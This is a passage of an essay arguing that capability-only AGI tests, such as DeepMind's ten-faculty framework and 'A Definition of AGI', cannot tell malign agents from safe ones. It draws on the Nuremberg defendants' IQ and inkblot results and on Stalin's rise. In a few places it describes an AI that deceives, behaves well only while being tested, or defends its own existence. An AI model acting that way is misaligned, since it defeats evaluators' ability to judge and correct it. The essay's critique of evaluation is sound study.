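# What history's capable but malign leaders show about AGI tests that measure only ability

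## What a cognitive test of AGI measures and what it leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of mental work a person can do, whereas most software does only one kind of task. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still disagree about what would count as reaching AGI. In the last few years, several groups have tried to settle the question with batteries of tests like those psychologists use to study human minds, with separate tests for abilities such as memory, reasoning, planning and understanding other people.

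These tests measure ability, but whether an AGI would be safe also depends on what it would do with that ability. Some rulers in history were patient, organised, hard to distract and good at reading other people, and they killed on an enormous scale. If a test suite would have given such a ruler the same high mark as a humane ruler of similar gifts, the suite alone would not be enough to distinguish a dangerous agent from a safe one. Whether current suites have this defect depends on what they contain.

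### Can do and tends to do

A capability is what an agent can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words. For example, a locksmith and a burglar may be equally good with a lock pick but differ in which doors they open.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) defines a capability as a hidden property that explains a system's success across many tasks. More capability is always better under this definition, but an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity, which is a systematic tendency such as a bias, a taste for risk or a habit of flattering the user. An investor, for example, does badly by avoiding every risk or by avoiding none. So propensities can't be added to an ability test as one more scale on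 which higher is better, which is why the paper introduces a different mathematical model for them.

One of the paper's examples is a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It produces the best rota when gender and age are not involved, and otherwise a worse and unfair one. An examiner who looked only at its best work would find nothing wrong. In the paper's view, risk comes from sufficient capability and certain propensities together. European regulators have taken a similar view. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as sources of systemic risk both capabilities, such as offensive hacking or evading human oversight, and propensities, such as lawlessness or misalignment with human intent.

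*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Examiners see only performance. This hardly matters in a school exam, because most candidates try, but it does when an agent has some reason not to try, or tries only because someone is marking.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), builds on an earlier DeepMind scheme called "Levels of AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes that scheme as rating systems on performance (how well they do) and generality (how widely), with autonomy as a separate axis. Autonomy there concerns how people and the system work together, so it is not a propensity in the sense used here. The levels followed human percentiles.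 The main ones, according to Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*, are "competent", which requires beating the 50th percentile of skilled people, and "expert", which requires beating the 90th.

What the older scheme lacked was an account of which abilities to test. The new framework supplies one, in the form of ten cognitive faculties, a faculty being a broad mental ability that evaluators score separately. Eight are basic:

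- perception, which extracts and processes information from the senses;
- generation, which produces speech, text, movements or computer commands;
- attention, which focuses mental resources on what matters;
- learning, which acquires knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction;
- memory, which stores and retrieves information over time;
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions;
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
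- executive functions, which direct behaviour towards goals and include planning, inhibition and flexibility.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each draw on several of the basic eight. The test is designed to measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how, so a neural network and a person can both take it.

The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty, and the set should vary in difficulty and format. The tasks should also stay private so that the answers cannot have appeared in the system's training data. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative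 sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, which is a lower bar than the skilled workers of the "Levels" scheme. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties. These percentages form its cognitive profile.

A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on anything tested, but the paper calls for further scrutiny before anyone concludes much from that, since no practical sample contains the full range of human talent. It also calls for error bars, because tasks can be badly written or fail to isolate the intended faculty, and the same system can give very different answers to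 the same question on two occasions.

Much of this testing is still only planned. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the Google blog post that announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries have since produced working tests, including a benchmark for executive functions that won a prize in its track. The blogger zxsimon describes the thinking behind it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. None of the five tracks was for propensities.

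### Abilities that serve any end

Executive functions and social cognition are also the faculties that someone studying tyrants would examine first. The paper's appendix divides each faculty into narrower abilities, several of which would be about as useful to a secret-police chief as to a famine-relief organiser.

The appendix defines planning as the ability to put together sequences of future actions that reach a specific goal, and goal setting and maintenance as the ability to form goals and hold on to them to guide behaviour. Neither definition restricts the goal, and a general account of intelligence probably could not do so and remain general. The appendix defines inhibitory control as the ability to suppress a habitual response in favour of a more controlled one that suits the goal. A surgeon uses it to keep a steady hand while cutting into a child, and an official can use it to sign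 a list of names despite feeling pity for the people on it.

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want, feel and intend. Mediators and interrogators both need it. The appendix's definition includes understanding other people's feelings but not caring about them. The two are easy to confuse, and everyday words like "empathy" cover both.

Burnell and colleagues list persuasion and deception under social skills, alongside cooperation and negotiation. They define persuasion as the ability to influence what people believe or do, and deception as the ability to mislead people, by hiding or disguising one's intentions or actions, to achieve goals. They note that either could be considered a harmful capability, depending on the context. They are right, and the same could be said of planning, but the note doesn't affect the score. The profile treats more of any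 ability as better, and the protocol makes no exception for deception, so a system that deceives better gets a better profile, other things being equal.

One entry under metacognition, knowledge of one's own tendencies and patterns of behaviour, comes close to covering propensities. But it scores only how accurately the agent understands its tendencies, whatever they are. A cruel man who knows he is cruel would score higher than a gentle man who imagines himself ruthless.

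"Social skills" is the harder case. The appendix defines these as the ability to recognise, understand and act according to social norms or expectations. On a strict reading, this doesn't include a propensity, because the definition begins with "the ability to", even though acting according to norms sounds like conduct. Someone who follows the norms only while others are watching has that ability in full.

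In practice, a cognitive test may reveal a little about a system's propensities. If a task presents an awkward social situation and gives a mark for the considerate reply, a system that knows that reply but habitually gives a rude one will lose the mark, and its low score will partly reflect a propensity. This is poor evidence, because unwillingness and inability produce the same wrong answer and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. An agent that wants a good score will also be considerate for the length of the test. Social norms vary by setting as well, and an office that organises deportations has its own, which a socially skilled newcomer will learn quickly.

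Good dispositions can also lower a system's score on a test of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. By the same logic, an agent that dislikes lying may do poorly on a deception task it could have passed, and its scruples would then appear in its profile as a weakness.

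### What the authors do not claim

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind recognize this gap and give propensities their own heading in the discussion. These include a system's willingness to take risks, its alignment with human values, and how it usually solves problems and deals with people. They write that these factors will significantly affect how safe and reliable a system is, and that evaluators need robust tools for assessing them. They call the subject critical for deployment decisions and governance, but say a full account is "beyond the scope of this paper". They refer readers to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues and to *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), and suggest that a human baseline could help in understanding propensities, as it does for abilities. They also warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will actually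 do.

The criticism therefore applies to using the profile alone, which the authors do not recommend. It still matters, because people share a chart with ten bars more readily than the discussion printed after it. Burnell and Kelly's announcement explains the ten faculties, the three stages and the prize money, but does not mention propensities. That omission is normal for a short blog post, but the post is the version most people will read.

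### A second test with the same gap

DeepMind's list is one of several, and a different list might have covered more of an agent's character. The obvious comparison is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus. Several of them are well known for warning about AI, so the group is hardly indifferent to its dangers. The paper defines AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

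"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built that theory over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together. Most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow the theory to some degree. The paper's list has ten broad components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total "AGI score". OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage.

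The test includes planning and theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning, but has no separate entries for persuasion, deception or inhibitory control. Morality appears only within common sense, which makes up 2% of the score. An illustrative question asks whether people would typically get angry on finding out that someone had burned children for fun, and a system must also get more than 80% on an existing set of questions about commonsense morality. These questions measure knowledge of what others condemn, not goodness. A sadist could pass, because he knows that people would be angry and hides what he does for that reason. GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense.

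The same paper contains a short glossary of types of AI that might matter strategically before or after AGI arrives. It includes "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens, "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out campaigns against critical infrastructure, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which can acquire resources and defend its own existence. Each definition is based on what the system can do. That is reasonable for a list of dangerous powers, but it puts an AI that could make a pathogen and never would in the same class as one that is looking for a chance to make one.

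Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that a single total score can hide a crippling deficit, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores with it. The profile gives more information about ability than the total does, but no more about propensity, because every score in it still measures an ability.

The figures of 27% and 57% are already old, although the project's own page still listed only those two models in August 2026. Scores like these go out of date fast. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel visual puzzles that tests only reasoning, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a single year (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). If other ability tests go the same way, the leading systems will all score near the top, and people will have to choose between them largely by how they behave.

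### The argument in symbols

The complaint can be put exactly. Write *c* for an agent's capability, *p* for its propensity, *h* for the harm one should expect from it once it has power to act, and *s* for its result on a capability-only test, meaning a test suite that scores abilities and does not score propensities. Then:

*h* = *H*(*c*, *p*)

*s* = *S*(*c*)

If two agents, A and B, have equal capability *c* but opposite propensities *p*, they get the same result *s*, because *S* depends only on *c*. Their expected harm differs because *H* also depends on *p*. A rule that uses only *s* therefore cannot put A and B in different classes. This holds whether *s* is one number, ten percentiles or a thousand finely graded subscores, as long as each depends only on capability.

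Suppose agents A and B could each do 1,000 units of damage if they tried, but A has a one in a thousand chance of trying and B has a one in two chance. The expected damage is 1 unit from A and 500 from B. If both agents became twice as capable, the expected damage would rise to 2 units from A and 1,000 from B, even though their test scores had improved by the same amount.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. A lot of harm does come from incompetence, and for this kind of harm a high score is reassuring. A planner who understands grain yields will cause fewer famines by mistake. But this only shows that capability affects *H* in more than one way, and *H* still depends on *p*.

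A more serious reply is that capability and propensity might go together. If clever agents were usually kinder, or usually crueller, then a score for cleverness would be indirect evidence about conduct. Bayes' rule says how much. Call an agent malign if it has a propensity for serious harm:

odds of malign after the test = odds of malign before the test × P(*s* | malign) / P(*s* | not malign)

If capability and propensity are independent, the last fraction equals 1 and the test leaves the odds unchanged. If malign agents were somewhat rarer among high scorers, the fraction for a high score might be 0.8. With a base rate of one malign agent in a hundred, a high score would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.8%, which is too small a reduction to justify trusting someone with an army. Finding out how strongly ability and decency go together in real people requires evidence.

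The remaining objection is that pairs like A and B don't exist or are too rare to worry about. There is already some evidence against this for AI systems and mild traits. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took six families of language models, pushed their tendencies up or down, and found that differences in propensity led to predictable differences in results between systems with similar capability profiles. Measurements of capability and propensity together also predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The traits included risk aversion, introversion and a preference for red over blue, which are much milder than a willingness to starve a province. Evidence about traits that severe has to come from people.

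### An old distinction

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book VI, chapter 12), Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to find and do whatever achieves a chosen goal. He thinks it deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is mere smartness or villainy when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness, but he thinks nobody can have it without also being good. A test of practical wisdom in this full sense would therefore exclude a tyrant. The planning and problem-solving tasks in modern frameworks, however, test cleverness, because they score how well an agent reaches a goal and not which goals it picks for itself.

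Kant goes further and argues that ability can make a bad person worse. His *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), better known in English as the *Groundwork*, opens with the claim that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Intelligence, wit, judgement, courage and perseverance are good for many purposes, but they can become very bad in a person whose will is not good. Later in the *First Section* he considers self-control and calm deliberation, which ancient writers had praised without reservation, and remarks that "the coolness of a villain" makes him far more dangerous. Under the categories in DeepMind's appendix, that coolness would count as inhibitory control and score in a high percentile.

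In discussions of AI, the most familiar version of the idea that ability and goals are separate is the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This claim about which agents are possible leaves open how common the bad combinations are. It also leaves open whether the processes that produce capable agents, such as schooling, political careers or the training of a neural network, tend to favour some combinations. A sceptic can therefore accept the thesis and still think that very able and very dangerous agents are rare.

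### Questions for the historical cases

That is where rulers come in. A malign leader, for this purpose, is a ruler or senior official who knowingly caused mass death or terror, or who persisted in a policy after learning that it was causing them. The definition leaves out leaders who blundered and stopped. Four questions then apply to each case:

- What shows that this person was able?
- Which warning signs were on record before the harm?
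- Who saw them?
- What would an ability profile alone have said?

Winning power is not enough to show ability, since people also win it through luck, violence or weak opponents. Better evidence is specific, such as a memory that colleagues remarked on, a plan that took years to carry out, or a correct guess about a rival's next move. For warning signs, the date of the evidence matters most, because almost any detail of a man's youth looks sinister to a biographer who knows he later ordered a massacre. A letter or speech from before the harm is stronger evidence than a recollection from after it, and stronger still if someone at the time drew the right conclusion from it. Even then, a sign that was present in one tyrant may be a poor sign in general, since plenty of people are rude to colleagues or write violent pamphlets and never hurt anybody.

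The ability profile of a dead ruler is a guess based on judgement, not a measurement. DeepMind's protocol needs the subject and a large sample of other people to do the same tasks under the same conditions, which these rulers never did. The surviving evidence is testimony, much of it from courtiers, enemies and people with their own conduct to explain. It covers the ten faculties very unevenly, with a good deal on persuasion and memory for names and almost nothing on attention span. It is also hard to separate a ruler's own abilities from those of the state he ran. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating an AI system with its tools attached, and they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. A dictator's tools were ministries, informers and a party. A reader of biographies can say with some confidence that a man was a far better planner than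 most people around him, but placing him at the 94th percentile would be invention. The main exception to this lack of test results is a group of defendants at Nuremberg, to whom psychologists gave intelligence tests in prison.

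## The Nuremberg defendants: intelligence tests and inkblots

In the autumn of 1945 the Allies brought the most senior Nazis they could find to Nuremberg for trial before an International Military Tribunal. They indicted 24 men, 21 of whom sat in the dock. All 21 took an intelligence test in prison. Most also took the Rorschach inkblot test, which many American specialists then thought was the best way to examine a personality. The results include ability scores for a group of senior officials in a murderous state, along with an early attempt to measure their character.

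The prisoners were tested by two Americans, the prison psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert. Kelley was an expert on the inkblots but spoke no German, while Gilbert spoke it fluently but had little experience with the inkblots. Their official job was to judge whether the prisoners were fit for trial and to keep up their morale. Both also hoped to discover what was wrong with the Nazi leaders and to be the first to publish it. Dimsdale (2013) calls their partnership a "collaboration from hell" in *Anatomy of Malice*, a lecture on the case.

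*Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) reports that a group of medical societies also wrote to the chief American prosecutor in June 1945 to ask for psychological tests of the war criminals. They asked that any executioner shoot the men in the chest, to keep the brains intact for autopsy.

### The scores

Gilbert used a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a common American intelligence test. Its tasks include repeating strings of digits, doing mental arithmetic, saying how two things are alike and copying patterns with coloured blocks. The standard English version also includes a question about what to do with a sealed, stamped letter found in the street. A dishonest person can answer it correctly, as they can the morality questions in "A Definition of AGI".

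The website Famous Trials lists the defendants' scores and what became of them:

| Defendant | Post | IQ | Tribunal's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schacht | Head of the central bank | 143 | Acquittal |
| Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death |
| Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death |
| Dönitz | Submarine commander, later head of the navy | 138 | 10 years |
| Papen | Vice-chancellor, then ambassador | 134 | Acquittal |
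| Raeder | Head of the navy until 1943 | 134 | Life |
| Frank | Governor of occupied Poland | 130 | Death |
| Fritzsche | Radio propagandist | 130 | Acquittal |
| Schirach | Leader of the Hitler Youth | 130 | 20 years |
| Ribbentrop | Foreign minister | 129 | Death |
| Keitel | Chief of staff, high command | 129 | Death |
| Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years |
| Jodl | Chief of operations, high command | 127 | Death |
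| Rosenberg | Minister for the occupied East | 127 | Death |
| Neurath | Foreign minister until 1938 | 125 | 15 years |
| Funk | Economics minister | 124 | Life |
| Frick | Interior minister | 124 | Death |
| Hess | Deputy party leader | 120 | Life |
| Sauckel | Head of forced-labour recruitment | 118 | Death |
| Kaltenbrunner | Head of the security police | 113 | Death |
| Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 | Death |

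The defendants' mean score is 128, while the average person scores 100 on this scale. *At the Nuremberg trials several Nazi leaders achieved genius-level scores* (Blazeski, 2016) reports that the test's makers counted 80 to 119 as normal and 128 or more as "very superior", a band that held about 2.2% of people. Twelve of the 21 defendants reached that band, and none of the 21 scored below average. Published copies of the list differ slightly, and History Room (2021) gives Neurath 123.

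A Wechsler IQ is adjusted for age, so it compares a person only with others of the same age. Older people tend to do worse on the timed tasks, so Schacht, who was 68, needed fewer points than Speer, who was 40, to get the same IQ. Schacht's 143 means that he was exceptional for his age, but his lead over Speer in ability was probably smaller than the 15-point gap in their IQs. DeepMind's protocol makes no such adjustment, so the older defendants would score lower under it.

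The adapted test had other limits. Its norms came from Americans, mostly New Yorkers, and translation can make a question easier or harder. The prisoners took it while living in solitary cells, with a light on all night and a guard watching through the door. A gap of two or three points between two of these men is not meaningful. The test also covered only part of what made them effective. Its digit strings and block patterns measured memory and reasoning, but no task required anyone to persuade a hostile audience or follow a plan for ten years.

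Most of the defendants seem to have tried. They were bored, and Dimsdale says that they enjoyed the tests and competed over their IQs. Rudolf Hess may not have tried. He had flown to Scotland in 1941 on his own peace mission, and in prison he claimed to have lost his memory. A panel of doctors thought he was faking part of the loss. According to Jewish Review of Books' *Psychology at Nuremberg*, he then announced at a hearing that he had faked it for tactical reasons. A tribunal document reproduced on the website PHDN says that Gilbert found Hess's intelligence normal and in some instances above average. No one knows how much Hess was holding back, so his score of 120 is only a lower limit.

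### Scores and verdicts

If intelligence had separated the worst of these men from the rest, their scores should line up in some way with the judgments. The three men whom the tribunal acquitted scored 143, 134 and 130:

(143 + 134 + 130) / 3 = 135.7

The same sum for the other groups gives:

| Tribunal's decision | Men | Mean IQ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | 3 | 135.7 | 130 | 143 |
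| Prison | 7 | 128.4 | 120 | 138 |
| Death | 11 | 125.6 | 106 | 141 |

Göring poisoned himself the night before his execution. Without him, the ten men who were actually hanged average 124.4.

Mean scores fall as the sentences get harsher, but the groups overlap a great deal. The highest pass mark that all three acquitted men would meet is 130. It would also pass three men who went to prison and three who were sentenced to death (Seyss-Inquart, Göring and Frank). The scores barely distinguish the men sent to prison from those sentenced to death. If one man is picked at random from each of these two groups, the man sent to prison has the higher score 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

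The lead of the acquitted is larger but rests on three people. Three names drawn at random would average 135.7 or more in 63 of the 1,330 possible draws, or about one in 21. That would be weak evidence even if this were the only comparison the table allowed, and it allows others. The age adjustment probably also raised the average, since Schacht and Papen were both in their late sixties. A clever defendant may also be better at defending himself, or may have been more careful years earlier about what he signed.

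A verdict is also a crude measure of conduct. Sauckel deported about five million people to forced labour in Germany. Speer sent him estimates of how many workers he needed, then divided the workers among the arms factories. Sauckel was hanged and Speer served 20 years. Schacht, the top scorer, had backed Hitler early and helped finance rearmament, but he also spent ten months of 1944 in a concentration camp on suspicion of plotting against him. German courts later convicted both Schacht and Fritzsche, whom the Nuremberg tribunal had acquitted. According to Famous Trials, Papen stayed in office after he learned of political killings. Some of the 21 were clearly malign leaders in the sense used here, but Fritzsche, who read propaganda on the radio, was hardly a leader.

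A safety test would have to compare dangerous people with harmless ones, and the Nuremberg results include only the defendants. About 2.2% of adults, or 22,000 in every million, would score 128 or more, and nearly all of them will never order a killing. Among the defendants, 57% scored that high, about 26 times the public rate. Many of them were ministers, admirals and generals, who probably score well above average in any country, so applying Bayes' rule without allowing for rank would make a high IQ look like strong evidence of malice. The right comparison is with the cabinets and general staffs of humane governments, but nobody gave them the test. Statistical studies of rulers are a better guide to how ability relates to conduct. An examiner at Nuremberg with only the IQ list would have had no reason to keep Seyss-Inquart out of office and some reason to promote him.

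### What the inkblots were supposed to reveal

The prison staff also tried to measure character, using the inkblot test that the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published shortly before his death in 1922. The examiner shows ten cards, each with a symmetrical blot of ink, and asks what each might be and then what in the blot suggested that answer. An expert scores the answer, but also whether the person responded to shape, shading or colour, whether they used the whole blot or a detail, and how quickly they answered. Americans in the 1940s expected a great deal from the test. According to *The Legacy of Hermann Rorschach and His Inkblots*, Bruno Klopfer argued in his 1942 manual, which Kelley helped to write, that the way a person organises the blots reveals motives and impulses and the capacity to control them. If that were true, the test would have measured something close to propensity.

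Damion Searls writes in *The Nazi Mind* (The Paris Review) that Kelley gave the inkblot test to eight prisoners and Gilbert to sixteen, five of whom Kelley had already tested. Nobody had ordered the testing, and the prosecutors never used the results. The answers varied widely. Shown the second card, which has red patches, Göring laughed and saw two dancing figures. Speer said "a butterfly" and would not add anything. Hess saw two men talking about a crime, with blood on their minds. Some men's records looked disturbed, while Schacht's looked like that of an exceptionally well-adjusted man.

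Kelley and Gilbert agreed that the prisoners were sane, but on little else. Kelley wrote in 1946 that they were "essentially sane" and that any country could produce men like them. He thought strong, aggressive, self-centred people like Göring were not rare, could be found in America "behind big desks deciding big affairs", and became dangerous when they got the chance to seize power. He heard politicians in the American South express the same racial prejudice as the Nazis. Gilbert thought the leaders were psychopaths, ruthless and unfeeling behind a friendly manner, and different in kind from normal people.

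Gilbert and Kelley also disagreed about individual defendants. Gilbert found Streicher paranoid, while Kelley read Streicher's inkblot responses as those of a normal man with signs of depression. Kelley saw intelligence and ambition in Göring's inkblot record. Gilbert saw average intelligence and cowardice, although his own IQ test had given Göring 138. After the verdict, Göring asked what the inkblots had shown. Gilbert replied that Göring had tried to flick the red spot off a card with his finger, as if wiping away blood, and that this made him "a moral coward". Searls doubts that Gilbert learned anything from the card that he hadn't already learned from Göring's behaviour and history.

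Neither man was a neutral witness, and each had a book to sell. Kelley carried letters to Göring's wife, and according to Scientific American, his private papers show that he came to find Göring captivating and even likeable. Gilbert loathed the prisoners. The Spectator's *Psychologist at Nuremberg* (1948), a review of his published diary, said he seemed to have brought them "the prosecutor's lash" instead of comfort.

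One of Kelley's readings got an outside check. He inferred frontal lobe damage from the inkblot responses of Robert Ley, head of the Nazi labour organisation. After Ley hanged himself before the trial, an army pathologist examined his brain and found that the frontal lobes had shrunk. But Ley had a stammer and a long history of head injuries, and he drank heavily, so a doctor could have made the same guess without the inkblot test.

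The quarrel over "psychopath" was partly about terminology. Gilbert told the tribunal, in a comment on Hess that PHDN also reproduces, that psychiatrists did not agree on terms like "psychopathic constitution", which meant different things in English and German. Brunner (2001), in *Oh Those Crazy Cards Again*, a history of the debate, finds that the two sides described the men in surprisingly similar ways, and that the real disagreement was political, about how far anyone can trust leaders at all. That seems right for Göring, whom both Gilbert and Kelley considered corrupt and brutal. They disagreed about how common such people are, which matters more to a test designer than the label. If Kelley was right that a great many businessmen have the same traits, a test that detects those traits will flag all of them, though very few will ever be in a position to do what Göring did.

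### The blind test

For years nobody could settle the matter, partly because the two men threatened each other over who owned the records. In 1947 Molly Harrower, a leading inkblot expert who was on good terms with both, asked ten colleagues to analyse them. All ten declined, saying they were too busy. Harrower later suggested that they did so because the records did not fit the belief, common among experts in 1946, that evil was black and white and that a psychological test must be able to score it.

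Florence Miale and Michael Selzer finally published Gilbert's records in a 1975 book, and concluded that the leaders were a uniform group of warped psychopaths. But they knew whose answers they were reading. According to Neuroskeptic, they took the red hats on Göring's dancing men as a sign that he was preoccupied with status. They could probably have read almost any answer from Göring in a similar way.

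Harrower tried again around 1976, this time hiding the names. She sent ten experts a set of records from three groups: the Nuremberg defendants, Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients. Each record had a colour for its group and a number from one to four for how well the person functioned mentally. The experts did not know what either code meant.

She first asked the ten experts whether the records made more sense sorted by colour or by number. If the Nazi records shared a distinctive pattern, colour should have been a natural choice, but all ten experts chose number. This is only limited evidence against such a pattern, because the experts could have noticed a faint one and still found mental functioning the more obvious way to sort.

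In the second, fairer task, Harrower showed the experts the records one group at a time and gave them a list of possible labels, which included clergy, war criminals, assassins, civil rights leaders and people facing a death sentence. In Dimsdale's account, the experts guessed that the Nazis were a cross-section of the middle class, successful adults in the public eye, or clergy, even though "war criminals" was on the list. They took the ministers for successful adults in the public eye, and the patients, who had harmed nobody, for political assassins or people facing a death sentence.

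Later researchers scored the records by fixed rules instead of interpreting them freely. In *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals* (1989), Zillmer, Archer and Castino used a standardised scoring system and a computer program on the records of the leaders who had received life or death sentences. They found that no single mental disorder fitted the group and that some men showed much more disturbance than others. They argued that earlier writers had read too much into single answers and forced very different people into one "Nazi personality". A 1995 book by Zillmer, Harrower and colleagues added records from Danish collaborators and ordinary German occupation staff, and its last chapter is called "The Myth of the Nazi Personality". Searls mentions a few traits that the leaders' records shared, such as a lack of introspection and a chameleon-like readiness to adapt to orders, but says that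 the differences far outweighed them.

### Ordinary men or a poor instrument

Kelley thought the inkblot tests showed nothing special about these men because there was nothing special about them, and that their situation had made them dangerous. Two famous works from the 1960s seem to support him. The philosopher Hannah Arendt attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a shallow careerist who had hardly thought about what he was doing, and called this the "banality of evil". In the same year the psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment he had run at Yale. He told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory and ordered them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other man was an accomplice. Of 40 volunteers,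 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone in a later version, only about a fifth did, so what these ordinary people did depended heavily on the situation.

But in Milgram's first experiment, 14 people refused to finish, in the same room and under the same orders as the 26 who obeyed, so something about the people themselves must have made part of the difference. Arendt's portrait of Eichmann has also lost credibility. He had talked at length to fellow Nazis in Argentina before his capture, and the philosopher Bettina Stangneth used recordings of those conversations in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* to show that he was a committed antisemite who was proud of his work. He was on trial for his life, and the dull clerk he appeared to be in court was at least partly a performance.

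Milgram's volunteers are also a poor comparison for the Nazi leaders. They walked into a situation that someone else had designed, and it ended within the hour. Göring helped to build the Gestapo and Frick drafted the Nuremberg Laws against the Jews, so they helped create the situation that other Germans had to live in. The economics minister, Walther Funk, told Gilbert that he should have resigned in 1938, when he saw how the regime was robbing the Jews, so he knew he'd had a choice. Even Kelley didn't put everything down to circumstances, since he thought it took aggressive, self-centred people to use the opportunity. Situations probably explain a lot of what guards and clerks did, but much less of what was done by ministers who stayed for twelve years.

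The other interpretation is that the test was at fault. Gilbert was new to the inkblot cards, Kelley worked through an interpreter, and five of the men had already seen the blots when Gilbert showed them. As Dimsdale points out in Jewish Currents, nobody knows what would count as a strange answer from a jailed minister who expects to be hanged. Most importantly, no one had first shown that inkblots could identify people who would do serious harm if given power.

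The blots did carry some information, since Harrower's experts could use them to sort people by how well they functioned. *Hermann Rorschach*, a short history of the test, calls its scientific value questionable because of weak validation, but also mentions a large 2013 study that found it better at diagnosing mental illness than people had believed. Most of the defendants were not mentally ill, however, and a test that is quite good at detecting mental illness can still be useless for detecting a willingness to deport people.

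The Nuremberg records are consistent with both readings. Experts should fail to pick the men out if they were psychologically ordinary, but also if they were unusual in some way that inkblots don't detect. The failure would be informative only if the test had already worked on people whose conduct was known. Likewise, adding a score for an AI system's propensities to its ability score helps only if someone has checked that the propensity score predicts what the system will do.

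The judges reached their verdicts without either test. They had Frank's diary, in which he wrote about eliminating the Jews, and orders signed by Keitel. Much of the evidence came to light only after the killing, but some had been public for years. Frick's laws dated from 1935, and newspaper readers knew what Streicher wanted.

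## Stalin: an early warning about character that was set aside

Vladimir Lenin assessed Joseph Stalin in writing years before Stalin's worst acts, whereas the psychologists at Nuremberg examined their subjects after the killing was over. Lenin led the Communist party that seized power in Russia in 1917, and Stalin was its chief administrator. In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin considered his senior colleagues' abilities and characters separately, and he advised the party to move Stalin to another job. The colleagues read this advice but kept Stalin where he was. He was dictator by 1929 and remained so until his death in 1953.

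### A very able administrator

Stalin's defeated rivals often called him a mediocrity. Few historians now agree, having had access since the 1990s to a mass of once-secret Soviet papers. Stephen Kotkin and Oleg Khlevniuk, a researcher at Russia's state archive who wrote *Stalin* (2015), have both studied these papers at length. Kotkin, then at Princeton, told Ullekh NP (2014), in *Stalin was a man of surpassing intelligence and willpower*, that a man of little talent could not have stayed in power for three decades, but also that Stalin was no genius and was often blinkered.

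Stalin was the son of a cobbler and a cleaner in Georgia, on the edge of the Russian empire. According to Anixneuseis' *When Stalin Faced Hitler*, he got good marks and published poems as a teenager, but left his seminary without taking the final exams. He kept reading for the rest of his life. Geoffrey Roberts writes in *Stalin's Library* that his collection was more than twice the size of his deputy Molotov's, which had about 10,000 books. Nearly 400 items that Stalin marked or annotated survive. After Lenin died in 1924, Stalin spent much of his reading time on the works of his rivals for the succession.

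He also got through a great deal of paperwork. Gellately (2015) writes in *Stalin*, a review of Khlevniuk's biography, that Stalin received 50 letters and reports a day even on holiday, and that some 3,000 people visited his Kremlin office over 30 years. He was good at choosing allies, too. He sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin.

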